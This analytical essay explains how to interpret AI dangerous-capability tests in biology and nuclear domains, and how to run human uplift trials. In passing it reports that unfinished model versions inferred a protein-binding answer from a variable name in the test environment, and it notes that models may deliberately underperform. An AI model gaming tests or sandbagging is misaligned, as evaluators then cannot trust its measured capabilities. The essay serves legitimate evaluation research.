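GPT-4.5's 9-point lead over GPT-4o on the expert nuclear set amounts to about eight questions out of 87. If the two models had taken different tests of that length, the gap would have had to be about 14 points to be statistically significant at the usual 5% level. They took the same test, though, which allows a tighter comparison:

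variance of (A − B) = variance of A + variance of B − 2 × covariance of A and B

The covariance measures how much the two models tend to miss the same questions. It is usually positive, so subtracting it reduces the uncertainty. In practice, an evaluator looks only at the questions on which the models disagree.

The strength of the evidence from GPT-4.5's eight-question lead over GPT-4o depends on how many questions only one of them got right. If the models were equally good, each of these disagreements would be like a coin toss. If there were only eight and GPT-4.5 was right on all of them, the lead would be unlikely to be chance, since equally good models would produce an eight-to-nothing split in either direction about once in 128 trials. If GPT-4.5 was right on 18 and GPT-4o on 10, the lead would still be eight questions, but equally good models would produce a gap at least that large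 almost one time in five. OpenAI did not publish how many disagreements went each way. Wang's rule of thumb, based on comparisons of many pairs of models, suggests that a gap on a test this size must be about 10 points to be significant, so the published lead falls just short.

Developers could detect smaller differences between models at little cost. Wang gives the example of a programming test with 164 questions. If the evaluator compares only total scores, two models of middling ability must differ by 11 points to be told apart. Comparing their results question by question lowers this to 8 points, and also averaging several answers to each question lowers it to between 2 and 4. Asking a model the same 87 questions 20 times costs almost nothing compared with hiring an expert to write more. A company could also publish how many questions only one of the two models got right, without revealing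 anything about the questions.

Small gaps between scores may be due to chance, even on long tests. *evalci* (2026), which describes software for comparing scores, says that a 2-point gap on a few thousand questions is often within the noise. For example, the versions of GPT-4.5 before and after refusal training differed by 2 points on 1,520 biology questions.

### What pushes a score down

Adding questions to a test makes its score more precise but does not remove bias. If a model refused half the questions on a million-question test, the score would still mismeasure the model's knowledge.

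Refusal training cut GPT-4.5's score on one stage of the long-form biology questions from 59% to 0%. On another stage, the score was already 0% before the training, when refusals should have been rare. A score of 0% can therefore mean either that the model refused to answer or that it could not answer correctly.

Evaluators can count refusals as wrong, count them as right, or leave them out. The table shows two published results under each rule. The figures marked "about" are calculated from the others, assuming that every refusal earned no credit in the raw score.

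| Refusals | Beam, World-Class Biology | GPT-6 Astra, TroubleshootingBench |
|---|---|---|
| Counted as wrong | 37.9% | 48.4% |
| Left out | 39.8% | about 57% |
| Counted as right | about 43% | 63.5% |

How refusals are scored hardly matters for Beam, which refused 4.9% of the time, but it changes GPT-6 Astra's score by 15 points. Leaving refusals out inflates the score of a model that refuses the hardest questions. As Reflection AI points out, it also means that different models may be scored on different sets of questions.

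Counting refusals as correct can also make a model appear to have gained knowledge when it has only refused more often. The LessWrong post *GPT 6 Astra the system card alignment and what comes next* quotes OpenAI as saying that some adjusted scores for GPT-6 Astra had jumped mostly because of safety training rather than greater ability.

Refusals aren't a stable property of a model. *BioSecBench-Refusal* (2026) reports that they varied between providers and from one run to the next. It also distinguishes refusals by the model from blocks by the company hosting it, so a researcher who tests a model through a public service may be measuring the company's filter.

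Testing a version of the model trained not to refuse removes most of the distortion caused by refusals, but the score may still be too low. On a test of predicting how mutations affect a protein, such a version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 0.35 and the ordinary version scored 0.40, where 1 is a perfect prediction. OpenAI reported the higher figure. The extra training may have reduced the model's ability, or the difference may be noise.

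Weak elicitation also lowers scores. OpenAI called its results for GPT-4.5 a lower bound, since better prompts, further training, longer attempts or different software might bring out more. For example, GPT-6 Astra scored 63% on ARC-AGI-3, a test set in unfamiliar interactive environments, and 99% with a new version of the software that connects the model to the test, according to ARC Prize, as quoted in noze's *GPT-6 Astra*. Multiple-choice questions need little software and probably leave less room for improvement. In *Deep Ignorance*, training the unfiltered model on tens of thousands of other multiple-choice questions raised its score on the more robust WMDP biology questions by only 2 points.

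The number of attempts matters more on long tasks. On one of SecureBio's DNA-design tasks, Beam averaged 27.9% over all its attempts, but 51.6% when Reflection AI counted only the best of three attempts for each target. The higher score applies to a user who can recognise the best attempt, which a novice may not be able to do. A model may also deliberately underperform, which is hard to detect.

Faulty answer keys mostly lower the scores of strong models, because a model that knows the right answer loses the mark, while one that guesses still has its usual chance of a mark. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) gave models several statistics exams and reviewed every multiple-choice question that at most one model had answered correctly. The review found two wrong keys among the 25 multiple-choice questions in a high-school exam, so a candidate who answered all 25 correctly would have scored 92% on them.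 It found none in the other two exams with multiple-choice questions.

A developer could run the same check on a private test without showing the test to anyone. But the check would miss an error in the answer key that repeats a common misconception, because models that have learned the misconception would give the same wrong answer. Their scores would then be too high.

### What pushes a score up

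Web access may explain deep research's 4-point lead over o1 and o3-mini on WMDP biology. A search can find the paper behind a question, or even the public file that contains the test and its answer key. A score with web access therefore overstates what the model itself knows. It may still be a good estimate of what a user could find out, but it should then be compared with the score of a person who also has a search engine.

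A model's training data may also have included the test. OpenAI suspects a similar problem in a cybersecurity test on which GPT-6 Astra scored 100%. The test is built from known software flaws, and in one task the model failed to exploit the flaw it was given, then succeeded by using a different one it had learned in training. OpenAI responded with a new test made from flaws disclosed after the model's training data ended. That is a good remedy in cybersecurity, where new flaws appear every week, but in biology and nuclear engineering it depends on finding experts with unpublished material.

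Memorising the answer key of WMDP does not make a model more dangerous, but learning the underlying papers gives it the knowledge that the test is meant to detect.

Models can guess some answers from the options alone, which is probably the largest known upward bias in WMDP biology scores. In *Deep Ignorance*, three open models scored between 50% and 55% without seeing the questions, about twice what random guessing would give. Memory of the test can't be the main reason, because the highest score came from Llama 3.3 70B, whose training data reportedly ended in December 2023, before WMDP came out.

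The same researchers' own unfiltered model scored 52.8% on the full set and 43.2% after they removed the 405 questions that all three models had guessed correctly. Corrected for blind guessing, the score fell from 37% to 24%, a loss of about a third of the model's apparent knowledge.

A model that answers a multiple-choice item correctly without seeing the question may still be using real knowledge. *BenchMarker* (2026) distinguishes picking the odd one out from working out what the missing question must have been and then answering it, which does use real knowledge. *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers* (2025) found both strategies in the written reasoning of recent models.

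The results in *Deep Ignorance* suggest that knowledge matters on the guessable questions too. The strictest filtering of biology documents from the training data cut the model's score on those questions from 73% to 49%, and from 43% to 35% on the rest. Filtering would not have removed superficial clues in the questions, such as the length of an answer. Reading how models answer the 405 guessable questions and rewriting the ones with obvious clues would be better than deleting them all.

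The software that runs a test can also reveal clues. OpenAI retired a protein-binding test partly for this reason. The model had to identify which of five candidate proteins would bind to a target and was not supposed to know that only one did. Some unfinished versions of the model inferred this from the name of a variable in the test environment.

### Unrepresentative human baselines

A poor human baseline does not change the model's score, but it changes the conclusion drawn from comparing the two. Experts who answer questions outside their specialties or make little effort lower the baseline and make the model look stronger, while exceptionally skilled recruits raise it and make the model look weaker.

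A human baseline from a small group depends heavily on chance. The TroubleshootingBench baseline of 36.4% is the 80th percentile of 12 scientists. Even if OpenAI had picked them at random from all qualified biologists, the true 80th percentile of the profession would lie within the range of the group's top six scores only about nine times in ten. OpenAI calls the threshold only "indicative".

Some of OpenAI's newest biology tests have no human baseline. In these tests, a model must predict the results of unpublished experiments. OpenAI set the pass marks after internal discussion and a survey of 14 outside experts. It said the marks were difficult to choose and that it expects to change them.

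## What a high or low score says about misuse

After correcting a score for guessing, refusals and faulty questions, a developer still has to work out what it implies about misuse. According to Li and colleagues, a model with a low score on WMDP probably lacks the knowledge needed to help with malicious use. They don't consider a high-scoring model necessarily unsafe, because it may be unable to combine what it knows into the sequence of steps needed to make a weapon.

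### The rule-out argument

A developer that treats a low score as a sign of safety is making a rule-out argument. *Safety Cases* (2024), a guide to justifying the safety of AI systems, describes a fuller version called an "inability argument". A red team lists the ways people could cause unacceptable harm with an unrestricted model. It then designs proxy tasks that a model would have to be able to do to help with any of them. If the model fails these tasks even after the developer has trained it to do them, the developer concludes that the model can't cause the harm.

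This argument can fail if an attacker finds a route that the red team missed, or if the extra training doesn't bring out everything the model can do. It can also fail if the model improves after release, when users give it new tools or train it further. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (2024), which applies the same reasoning to cyberattacks, treats the choice of tasks and the score that counts as dangerous as separate claims, each needing its own defence. A developer could pick realistic tasks and still set that score too high.

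SecureBio's *The Role of Evals in the Biorisk Evidence Hierarchy* defends tests as rule-out evidence but adds that a rule-out is only as good as the elicitation behind it. It also stresses that wrongly clearing a dangerous model costs far more than wrongly suspecting a harmless one. Write M for the cost of the first mistake, F for the cost of the second and p for the probability that the model is dangerous. Treating the model as dangerous is then the cheaper choice whenever:

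p > F ÷ (F + M)

If M is 100 times F, the developer should take precautions whenever the probability that the model is dangerous is above about 1%. A rule-out therefore requires about 99% confidence that the model is harmless.

### When every strong model scores high

A test result is evidence of danger only if dangerous models get that result more often than harmless ones. In terms of odds:

odds of danger after the test = odds before × (chance of the result if dangerous ÷ chance of the result if harmless)

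Suppose, with invented numbers, that a dangerous model would score high 98% of the time and a harmless one 20%. A low score then divides the odds that a model is dangerous by 40, while a high score multiplies them by about five. Now suppose models improve until even a harmless one scores high 95% of the time. A high score then multiplies the odds by only 1.03, which is almost no evidence of danger, and the low score that would have reassured the developer hardly ever occurs.

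WMDP biology had reached roughly this state by early 2025. That June, Ho and Berg reviewed the biological evaluations of eight AI companies. Automatically marked question-and-answer benchmarks made up about 40% of Anthropic's evaluations, half of OpenAI's and 80% of Google DeepMind's. The well-known public benchmarks had mostly saturated. Ho and Berg consider poor results on such tests a good sign and strong results highly ambiguous.

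They concluded that the companies' evaluations were not strong evidence that language models could enable amateurs to make biological weapons. They also thought Anthropic was largely right to add safeguards to Claude Opus 4 as a precaution. These positions are consistent because Anthropic could no longer rule out the danger, even though it had not found proof of it.

A harder test can restore the rule-out argument, but only for models that score low on it. Ho and Berg considered SecureBio's Virology Capabilities Test the most informative of the common public tests, and in mid-2025 the best model scored 43.8% on it. The leading models of late 2026 score well above that, so the argument doesn't apply to them on this test either. Ho and Berg had less confidence in ProtocolQA, partly because a real attacker could look up the correct version of a published procedure.

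### A harmful project as a chain of steps

To get from a score to a risk, an evaluator needs some account of everything else an attacker has to do. Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, propose a common way for companies to set danger levels. They estimate expected yearly harm by multiplying the number of attempts, the chance that an attempt succeeds and the harm from each success. If every step of an attempt is necessary, its chance of success is a product:

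P = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₖ

Each p is the chance that someone who has completed all the earlier steps will complete that one. The table applies this to an imaginary three-step project in which only the first step depends on knowledge. All the numbers are invented.

| Case | Knowledge | Step B | Step C | Whole project |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No model | 0.2 | 0.01 | 0.3 | 0.06% |
| Model helps with knowledge | 0.8 | 0.01 | 0.3 | 0.24% |
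| Perfect knowledge | 1.0 | 0.01 | 0.3 | 0.30% |
| Model helps with knowledge and step C | 0.8 | 0.01 | 0.6 | 0.48% |
| Model helps with all three | 0.8 | 0.02 | 0.6 | 0.96% |

A model that raises the probability of passing the knowledge step from 0.2 to 0.8 makes success four times as likely but adds only 0.18 percentage points to the overall chance of success. Even perfect knowledge can't raise that chance above 0.3%, because almost everyone still fails at step B or C. One model could therefore score much higher than another on a knowledge test while the risk from this project barely changed in absolute terms.

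The overall chance of success can rise much more if the model also helps with the other steps. Raising the chance at step B by only one percentage point, from 1% to 2%, doubles the overall chance. The chance at step B could in principle rise a hundredfold, compared with at most fivefold at the knowledge step. Evaluators should therefore be most interested in help with the hardest step.

Anterola and colleagues divide a biological attack into six stages and list information as the main barrier only at the first, planning. The usual tests cover that stage and parts of the third. There is no agreed test of AI assistance for two later stages, which they say have the highest potential consequences.

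Multiplying the success rates for each step can also make a project look harder than it is, because a team skilled enough for one step is more likely to manage the next. If the same 10% of teams can do each of two steps, 10% will complete both, but multiplying the rates gives 1%. Anterola and colleagues avoid this error by using the chance of success at each step given success at the earlier ones. An evaluator who tests each step on a separate group of people and multiplies the results would not avoid it.

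In addition, some steps can be completed in more than one way. For independent routes with chances r₁, r₂ and so on:

p = 1 − (1 − r₁) × (1 − r₂) × …

If step B had three such routes, each with a 1% chance, the chance of completing it would be almost 3%. The overall chance of success with the model's help on knowledge would rise from 0.24% to about 0.71%, so an estimate that considers only one route is a lower bound.

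Anterola and colleagues regard the reassurance from the chain model as temporary, because AI design tools and laboratory automation may turn some physical obstacles into information problems, which a language model can help with. That possibility is a reason to keep measuring the later steps, but it doesn't show that the obstacles have gone, since none of the work they cite demonstrates a complete attack.

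### Is the information already public?

Sceptics objected early on that biology tests measure only how well a model repeats what anyone could find with a search engine. *Dangerous capability tests should be harder* describes the dispute over models that scored in the top 1% of Biology Olympiad entrants. The objection is partly valid for WMDP, because its writers deliberately chose material that was safe to publish.

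This objection is much weaker for the Virology Capabilities Test. Experts averaged 22.1% on questions in their own specialties, even with internet access. If they could not find the answers by searching, a novice probably couldn't either. The leading models must therefore supply something that a search engine does not readily provide, although the scores don't measure how much it would help an attacker.

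Another reply is that public information can still take a lot of work to find and understand. *A call for a quantitative report card for AI bioterrorism* proposes treating capability as a cost instead of something a person either has or lacks. Jasper Götting, a researcher at SecureBio, makes a similar point in Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?*. He sees a stark difference between getting a synthesised answer to a question and searching for the pieces yourself, probably without success.

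In a hypothetical group of 1,000 people with some interest in a harmful project, perhaps 20 would spend 400 hours on background reading, while 200 would spend 40 hours. A model that cuts the reading from 400 hours to 40 would raise the share who finish it from 2% to 20%, even if it reveals nothing new. The added risk may be smaller than this suggests, because the 180 extra people are by assumption less determined, and many would give up at the next difficult step. This argument is strongest for projects in which reading is most of the work.

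### Tacit knowledge

A more serious objection is that written answers can't replace practical skill. Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, a biodefence scholar at George Mason University, argues this in *Rethinking the De-skilling Narrative in AI and Biological Weapons Policy*. Her main historical example is a Soviet factory that received detailed protocols and samples for a biological weapon designed elsewhere. Its staff needed five years to produce the weapon and succeeded only after some of the original scientists came to work with them.

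In her account, tacit knowledge includes unwritten laboratory tips, but also skills that individuals may not know they have, things a team knows that no single member does, and organisational habits that affect whether experiments work. A chatbot can't pass on most of this. She adds that novices can't tell when its advice is wrong.

In the RAND paper *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, Brent and McKelvey (2025) argue that safety assessments should stop relying on this barrier. They divide technical success into elements, such as obtaining materials and carrying out procedures, and argue that a model can describe each in words. They also discuss the Norwegian extremist Anders Breivik, who built a bomb in 2011. According to *Tacit Knowledge and Biosecurity* (2026), which summarises their argument, he had no formal scientific training and relied on online sources,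 persistence and repeated troubleshooting.

The Breivik case shows that a determined amateur can sometimes succeed without an apprenticeship, but not how often, since amateurs who failed seldom leave a record. It also concerns explosives, and Breivik didn't use a language model, so it is better evidence about what people could already do than about uplift. Brent and McKelvey's evidence about AI comes from dialogues in which they judged the models' guidance accurate. Those dialogues don't show what a reader could do with that guidance.

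SecureBio's researchers doubt the barrier for a different reason. They designed the Virology Capabilities Test to require hands-on knowledge, and OpenAI's o3 outscored 94% of expert virologists on it. Götting suggested to Transformer that some knowledge seems tacit only because people can't keep so many scattered facts in mind without years of experience to connect them, while a model can. Ho and Berg accept part of this argument and think high scores should reduce confidence in the barrier as a whole. But they distinguish physical skill, which comes from doing the work, from other kinds of tacit knowledge, and they point out that multiple-choice tests generally don't measure that skill.

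The two sides partly describe different projects. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's examples involve state programmes with teams, factories and production at scale, where communal knowledge matters a great deal. Brent and McKelvey focus mainly on what a motivated user could do with a model's guidance. An evaluator would need more evidence to apply either conclusion to the other case.

Her point about novices and wrong advice does apply to small projects, but the problem shrinks as models become more accurate. In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans attribute part of a laboratory trial's null result to the models' mistakes. In the chain model, it is best to treat practical skill as a step with a low but changeable chance of success. A troubleshooting score is evidence about the quality of the advice available at that step.

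### Intent, money and persistence

Tests of a model's knowledge don't measure whether anyone wants to use that knowledge in an attack. American universities award nearly 10,000 doctorates in biological and biomedical sciences each year, Transformer reports, yet biological attacks remain extremely rare. Few people with the skill to carry out such an attack want to do so. Fewer than a couple of dozen have occurred in history, too few to establish whether lack of knowledge has prevented more.

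*Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025), a report from the research organisation GovAI, models these missing factors with six parameters: the number of people of each type, the share who could make a virus in a laboratory, the share who would be caught or stopped, the share who would try in a given year, how often an attack would start an epidemic, and how many people would die.

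He then supposes that AI crosses two thresholds: in a trial, it enables an additional 10% of science graduates to make a complex virus, and experts judge that the attack plans it helps produce are satisfactory. With no new safeguards, the number of people who could carry out such a project rises from about 89,000 to 981,000. The yearly chance that a lone attacker causes an epidemic rises from 0.15% to about 1%, with a 90% range of 0.15% to 13%. Eleven outside reviewers gave median estimates of 0.1% and 0.6%.

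These chances are low because few people would try. Righetti estimates that only about three in 100 million science graduates with the ability would do so in a given year. But he doubles this figure for the AI scenario, because more people may attempt something that has become easier. Evaluators therefore can't assume that the share of capable people who would try will stay constant as ability grows.

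The model is useful because people who disagree can change one number and see the effect. But it does not take an exam score as an input, so someone still has to judge what a score of 58% on a virology test implies about the share of graduates who would succeed in a laboratory. SecureBio says the link between test performance and potential harm is poorly understood. Righetti's ranges are already very wide, and they would be even wider if they started from a multiple-choice result.

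Money and equipment are another missing factor. Virologists quoted by Ho and Berg say that a suitable laboratory is expensive and hard to assemble without attracting notice. The usual reply is that many people already have access to one. A model's help with knowledge could matter much more for them. If an insider has a 0.5 chance of succeeding at step B and 0.6 at step C (both figures are invented), raising the knowledge step from 0.6 to 0.9 increases their overall chance of success from 18% to 27%. That is 50 times the absolute gain of the novice in the table, from a smaller improvement in knowledge. Most of the biosecurity experts Transformer interviewed were more worried about skilled people than about novices.

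Persistence can make a project more likely to succeed than a test suggests. Someone with a 30% chance at step C who can make five independent attempts has an 83% chance of completing it:

1 − (1 − 0.3)⁵ ≈ 0.83

Real attempts are rarely independent, because a person who misunderstands a procedure will probably repeat the mistake. Each attempt also costs money and may attract attention. A model that can explain why the last attempt failed would make the next one more likely to succeed. This is a good reason to test troubleshooting, even though a written test can't measure how long someone would keep trying.

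### Nuclear weapons and the physical barrier

A model's knowledge of nuclear weapons is weaker evidence of risk than its knowledge of chemical or biological weapons because, as OpenAI points out, the main obstacle to building a nuclear weapon is physical. A nuclear weapon needs fissile material, which can sustain a nuclear chain reaction, and both the material and the plants for making it are hard to obtain. By contrast, OpenAI describes chemical and biological threats as the area of catastrophic risk with the lowest barriers to entry.

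In *Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley on Barriers to Bioweapons*, a Hear This Idea podcast interview, Ben Ouagrham-Gormley criticises analysts for assessing biological weapons with a framework designed for nuclear ones, which focuses on access to material and technology. Much biological equipment is sold commercially, so she thinks the main barrier is expertise. If she is right, a test of expertise is more relevant to biological weapons than to nuclear ones, even if it doesn't capture all the expertise needed.

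In the chain model, the physical barrier makes the probability at step B very small. If that probability were 1 in 100,000, raising the knowledge step from 0.2 to 0.8 would raise the total from 0.6 to 2.4 in a million, and a model with perfect knowledge could raise it only to 3 in a million. A developer who accepts this reasoning would reach nearly the same conclusion whether the model scored 40% or 100% on a nuclear exam, so the exam adds almost nothing to the case for safety.

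The argument that fissile material is too hard to obtain depends on security at every site that holds it. Someone who had already stolen enough would be past the hardest step, and technical knowledge could become the limiting factor. Even one success would also cause enormous harm, so a tiny probability doesn't make the expected harm negligible.

This reasoning doesn't cover radiological harm. A radiological weapon needs no fissile material, and hospitals and industry use radioactive sources in many places. OpenAI drew one conclusion about both kinds of weapon, although the barriers it named apply only to the nuclear kind. Radioactive sources are also controlled, but the physical step is easier, so knowledge can make a larger absolute difference. Consistent with this, Gupta and colleagues found material uplift only in radiological scenarios. A radiological weapon would normally do far less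 damage than a nuclear explosion. Developers should therefore report separate scores and conclusions for the two.

State programmes are a different exception. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a 2026 publication from the Washington policy institute CSIS, calls nuclear proliferation by far the most physically and institutionally difficult of the areas it examines. But it points out that the same model poses different risks in the hands of a novice, an expert and a state, because each begins with different resources. A government with a civilian nuclear programme may already have buildings, materials and trained staff, but may lack specialists or a way to avoid detection.

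Allison and Herzog (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation*, argue that language models might replace some scarce expertise in design and fuel production and, together with advanced manufacturing, could reduce the visible size of a nuclear programme. Inspectors have long focused on fissile material production because it needs large facilities or gives off detectable emissions. Final assembly of a weapon can take place in a small laboratory and is much harder to observe.

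Allison and Herzog represent the contest as a simple difference:

relative advantage = ability to evade detection − ability to detect

Allison and Herzog start evasion at 20 and detection at 50 because the consensus is that detection now has the advantage. They then assume that commercial AI improves evasion smoothly, while detection improves in jumps, usually after a crisis. The numbers are not measurements, and they present the index as a way to organise the problem, not as a forecast. Detection could gain more than they expect, since AI can help inspectors analyse satellite images and trade records.

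They discuss a counterargument from another scholar, Montgomery, that states may struggle to absorb new technology into nuclear programmes, as they have in the past. They reply that general-purpose AI is so widespread that most states will already have people who know how to use it. That seems right, but knowing how to use the software doesn't mean those people could turn its advice into a working plant.

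A nuclear knowledge score is more relevant to judging misuse by a state that already has nuclear facilities than by a lone attacker. But such a state has engineers who could pass a general exam in reactor physics. To estimate how much a model would help them, evaluators would need problems that those engineers cannot solve on their own.

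## Trials that measure uplift with human participants

To measure uplift, researchers usually recruit people with similar backgrounds and randomly assign them to work with either a language model and the internet or the internet alone. Both groups attempt the same task, ideally marked by graders who don't know which group produced which work. The difference between the groups' success rates is an estimate of absolute uplift.

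Randomly assigning participants to work with or without the model spreads talent and motivation roughly evenly between the groups, provided there are enough participants. If people chose their own group, the most motivated might all pick the model, and researchers could not separate its effect from the effect of motivation. Instead of using separate groups, some researchers have each person do some tasks with the model and others without, which makes better use of a small number of participants.

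Anthropic uses the internet as the comparison because it is the most easily accessible alternative to a model. These trials also measure the user's skill at getting help from the model and acting on it, which benchmarks leave out. The same model could give large uplift to people who ask good questions and almost none to others.

### Plans on paper

The first well-known trials appeared in early 2024. At RAND, Mouton, Lucas and Guest had 36 people, from novices to experts, plan a hypothetical biological attack. Access to a model made no significant difference, but the participants used public versions and were hampered by refusals. In OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation*, 50 biologists with doctorates and 50 students worked on similar tasks. The biologists used a research version of GPT-4 that answered risky questions directly. Access to GPT-4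 raised the biologists' accuracy by 0.88 points on a ten-point scale and the students' by 0.25, but neither gain was statistically significant. Both trials tested models that are now several generations old.

Anthropic continued to run trials of this kind. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025), part of a comparison of seven developers, describes one in which groups of 8 to 10 people had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group had only basic internet resources, and the other also had Claude with its safeguards removed. The consultancy Deloitte marked the plans against a rubric. According to *LLM novice uplift on dual use in silico biology tasks*, the groups with Claude showed notable uplift, which contributed to Anthropic's decision to put stricter safeguards on Claude Opus 4. But in a group of nine, one person who scores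 45 points above the rest raises the average by five points, so the choice of recruits can affect the result considerably.

The institute listed no trials at the other six developers. OpenAI's 2024 study evidently didn't count, perhaps because it concerned an older model.

By 2026 Anthropic was testing whether its models helped experts. In one trial, biologists with doctorates wrote a step-by-step protocol for reconstructing a difficult virus, and graders counted "critical failures", up to a maximum of 18. Anthropic published these averages for the participants who had a model:

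| Model | Time allowed | Score (out of 1) | Critical failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 2 days | 0.50 | 8.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 3 days | 0.52 | 6.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4 days | 0.61 | 5.6 |

The results improve with the time allowed and do not follow the order in which the models came out, so they are little use for ranking the models. Anthropic acknowledges that the trials' conditions may partly explain why the results differ. The comparison between participants with the model and the internet group is more reliable, because both groups in the Opus 4.6 trial had three days. The participants with the model had significantly fewer critical failures.

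Anthropic also changed its threshold for concern. In earlier rounds, it had said that an average below 4.5 critical failures would be an important signal of growing capability. After further analysis and advice from experts, it lowered the figure to 1.8, which it considers closer to what someone would need to carry out a complex protocol. Online notes on the company's next relevant system card, titled *Section 2*, give an average of 4.3 for participants who used Claude Mythos Preview, which would have met the old criterion but is far from the new one. The lower figure is defensible, since even one critical failure could ruin a real project. But Anthropic adopted it after a model had already come within about one failure of the old one, and a threshold is less reassuring to outsiders when the company changes it as results approach it.

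In a second trial with Opus 4.6, 20 biologists with doctorates had up to 20 hours over three days to devise new biological workflows. Those with the model scored about twice as high as those without it. Anthropic had decided beforehand that it would need to see some complete successes as well as a significant difference, but expert graders did not broadly agree that any plan was highly creative or likely to succeed.

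A written plan's score is more informative about how many mistakes remain than about the chance that the plan would work. Doubling the score doesn't double that chance. If every plan in both groups contains a fatal mistake, all of them would fail, and uplift in the strict sense is zero even if one group's plans score higher.

### Novices sit the models' own tests

Benchmarks normally test a model alone. *LLM novice uplift on dual use in silico biology tasks*, published in February 2026 by researchers mainly from Scale AI and SecureBio, reports a trial in which people with little or no experience of complex biological experiments took eight of the same tests. Readers can therefore compare a model's score with the score of someone using it.

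Ten participants with backgrounds in subjects such as English and philosophy spent two months answering written and multiple-choice questions, sometimes with language models and sometimes with only the internet. The questions came from the Virology Capabilities Test, the Human Pathogen Capabilities Test, the Molecular Biology Capabilities Test, World-Class Biology, LAB-Bench (a set of biology research questions) and Humanity's Last Exam, which covers many academic subjects. Another 47 people, with science or engineering backgrounds and programming experience, did longer computer-based tasks from two other tests, Long-Form Virology and the Agentic Bio-Capabilities Benchmark. Each person usually did one task, either with or without models. The most involved tasks had a time limit of 13 hours.

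Participants with access to models could use several at once, including OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and, from halfway through, Claude Opus 4. Overall, they answered more than 17% of questions correctly, compared with about 5% for those using the internet alone. The paper describes this as being "4.16× more accurate", but 4.16 is an odds ratio, with a 95% confidence interval from 2.63 to 6.87. Odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. Multiplying the odds at 5% by 4.16 gives:

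(0.05 ÷ 0.95) × 4.16 ≈ 0.22

Odds of 0.22 correspond to a success rate of about 18%. Accuracy therefore rose by a factor of about 3.5, which is still a large effect.

The gain varied a great deal between tests. These are the scores that the paper discusses, in percent:

| Test | Novices, internet only | Novices with models | Experts, internet only | Models alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test | 5.1 | 27.7 | 22.2 | – |
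| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | 10.4 | 41.3 | 31.0 | 41.1 (average) |
| Molecular Biology Capabilities Test | – | 25.3 | 32.5 | 49.2 |
| LAB-Bench | – | 42.2 | – | 60.5 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | – | 27.8 | – | 10.7 (average), 21.1 (best) |
| DNA-fragment design task | 16.7 | 77.8 | – | – |
| Long-Form Virology | 58.2 | 53.4 | – | – |

Novices with language models outscored experts on three of the four tests that had an expert baseline, with molecular biology the exception. The comparison somewhat favors the novices, because they had ample time, while experts had 15 to 30 minutes for each question and no language model. A fairer test of whether expertise still helps would give the experts models too.

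On most tests, the best model working alone did better than people using models. The gap was widest in molecular biology, where novices got about half as many answers right as a model did alone. The graduates in DualChem, Scale AI's chemistry study, also seem to have lost marks that a strong model would have earned. Novices have to choose between models that disagree, and they may reject a correct answer. Participants who deferred more to the models tended to score higher.

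Humanity's Last Exam was the only test on which people with models clearly beat even the best model alone. The paper suggests that conversation with a model is especially valuable on open-ended questions. The result may instead reflect access to the exam questions, because a few participants found some posted in full online, and the researchers stopped collecting data on the exam early. Participants could also search the web, which may have helped them legitimately.

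Long-Form Virology was the only test on which models did not help. The researchers had given every participant the key scientific paper, so the task tested reading rather than finding the right source. If that explains the result, much of the uplift on the other tests may have come from finding information. But the researchers also accidentally left out a required part of the instructions, and some models refused to answer, so this test is weak evidence either way.

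Participants were overconfident in their answers. When people with models said they were 100% confident, they averaged about 45%, compared with 35% for people without models. In a real project, people relying on such answers would often be wrong about things they felt sure of.

The researchers were also struck that 89.6% of participants with access to models gave no sign of difficulty with safeguards, and concluded that safeguards hardly reduced dangerous use. The exam format probably contributed to the high figure, since short technical questions seldom trigger refusals. People planning an attack would have to ask about their actual aims or take care to hide them.

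The study's main weakness is its small and unusual sample. All the written and multiple-choice results come from ten people, and some participants had tested language models before. Another ten novices might do noticeably better or worse with the same models.

### Eight weeks in a laboratory

Written tests leave out the physical work that sceptics regard as the main obstacle. Ho and Berg thought answering the sceptics would probably require physical trials with people, and two teams have since published such trials.

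The smaller trial is a pilot at Los Alamos National Laboratory, reported in *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*. Ten employees with no laboratory experience attempted a common three-day procedure with low-risk materials. On their first attempt, three of the five people who could use OpenAI's o1 succeeded, compared with one of the five who had only the internet. If the model made no difference, chance would produce a gap at least that large in its favour about one time in four. After second attempts, the paper gives the internet group's total as three, although its counts add to two. Specialists also helped anyone who got stuck, which may have hidden some of the model's effect.

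The Los Alamos team's observations may be more useful than the score. In early sessions, a version of ChatGPT with audio and video gave volunteers confident instructions to press a red button on equipment that had none. The later text-only setup seemed to solve this, but people complained that o1's long answers slowed them down. The team recommends that future studies record how people use a model at each stage and stop pursuing statistical significance. That is good advice for a study of ten people, but a developer deciding on safeguards also needs to know how large the effect is, which requires more participants.

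*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes an eight-week trial in the summer of 2025, for which the nonprofit Active Site recruited 153 participants. Most were undergraduates, and none had more than two weeks of relevant laboratory experience. The researchers randomly assigned 77 participants to use the internet and models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the companies' safety filters off, and 76 to use the internet alone. Everyone first had four hours of general training in using language models. The trial had 39 four-hour sessions.

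Participants worked independently on five tasks that together modelled the process of making a virus, using low-risk materials. They received goals but no instructions. Blinded assessors checked the products against criteria set in advance. The main outcome, which the researchers had also registered in advance, was success at all three core tasks: cell culture, molecular cloning and virus production. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* gives the success rates for the separate tasks:

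| Task | Internet only | With models |
|---|---|---|
| Pipetting (warm-up) | 78% | 82% |
| Cell culture | 55% | 69% |
| Molecular cloning | 18% | 16% |
| Virus production | 12% | 18% |
| RNA measurement | 7% | 10% |
| **All three core tasks** | **6.6%** | **5.2%** |

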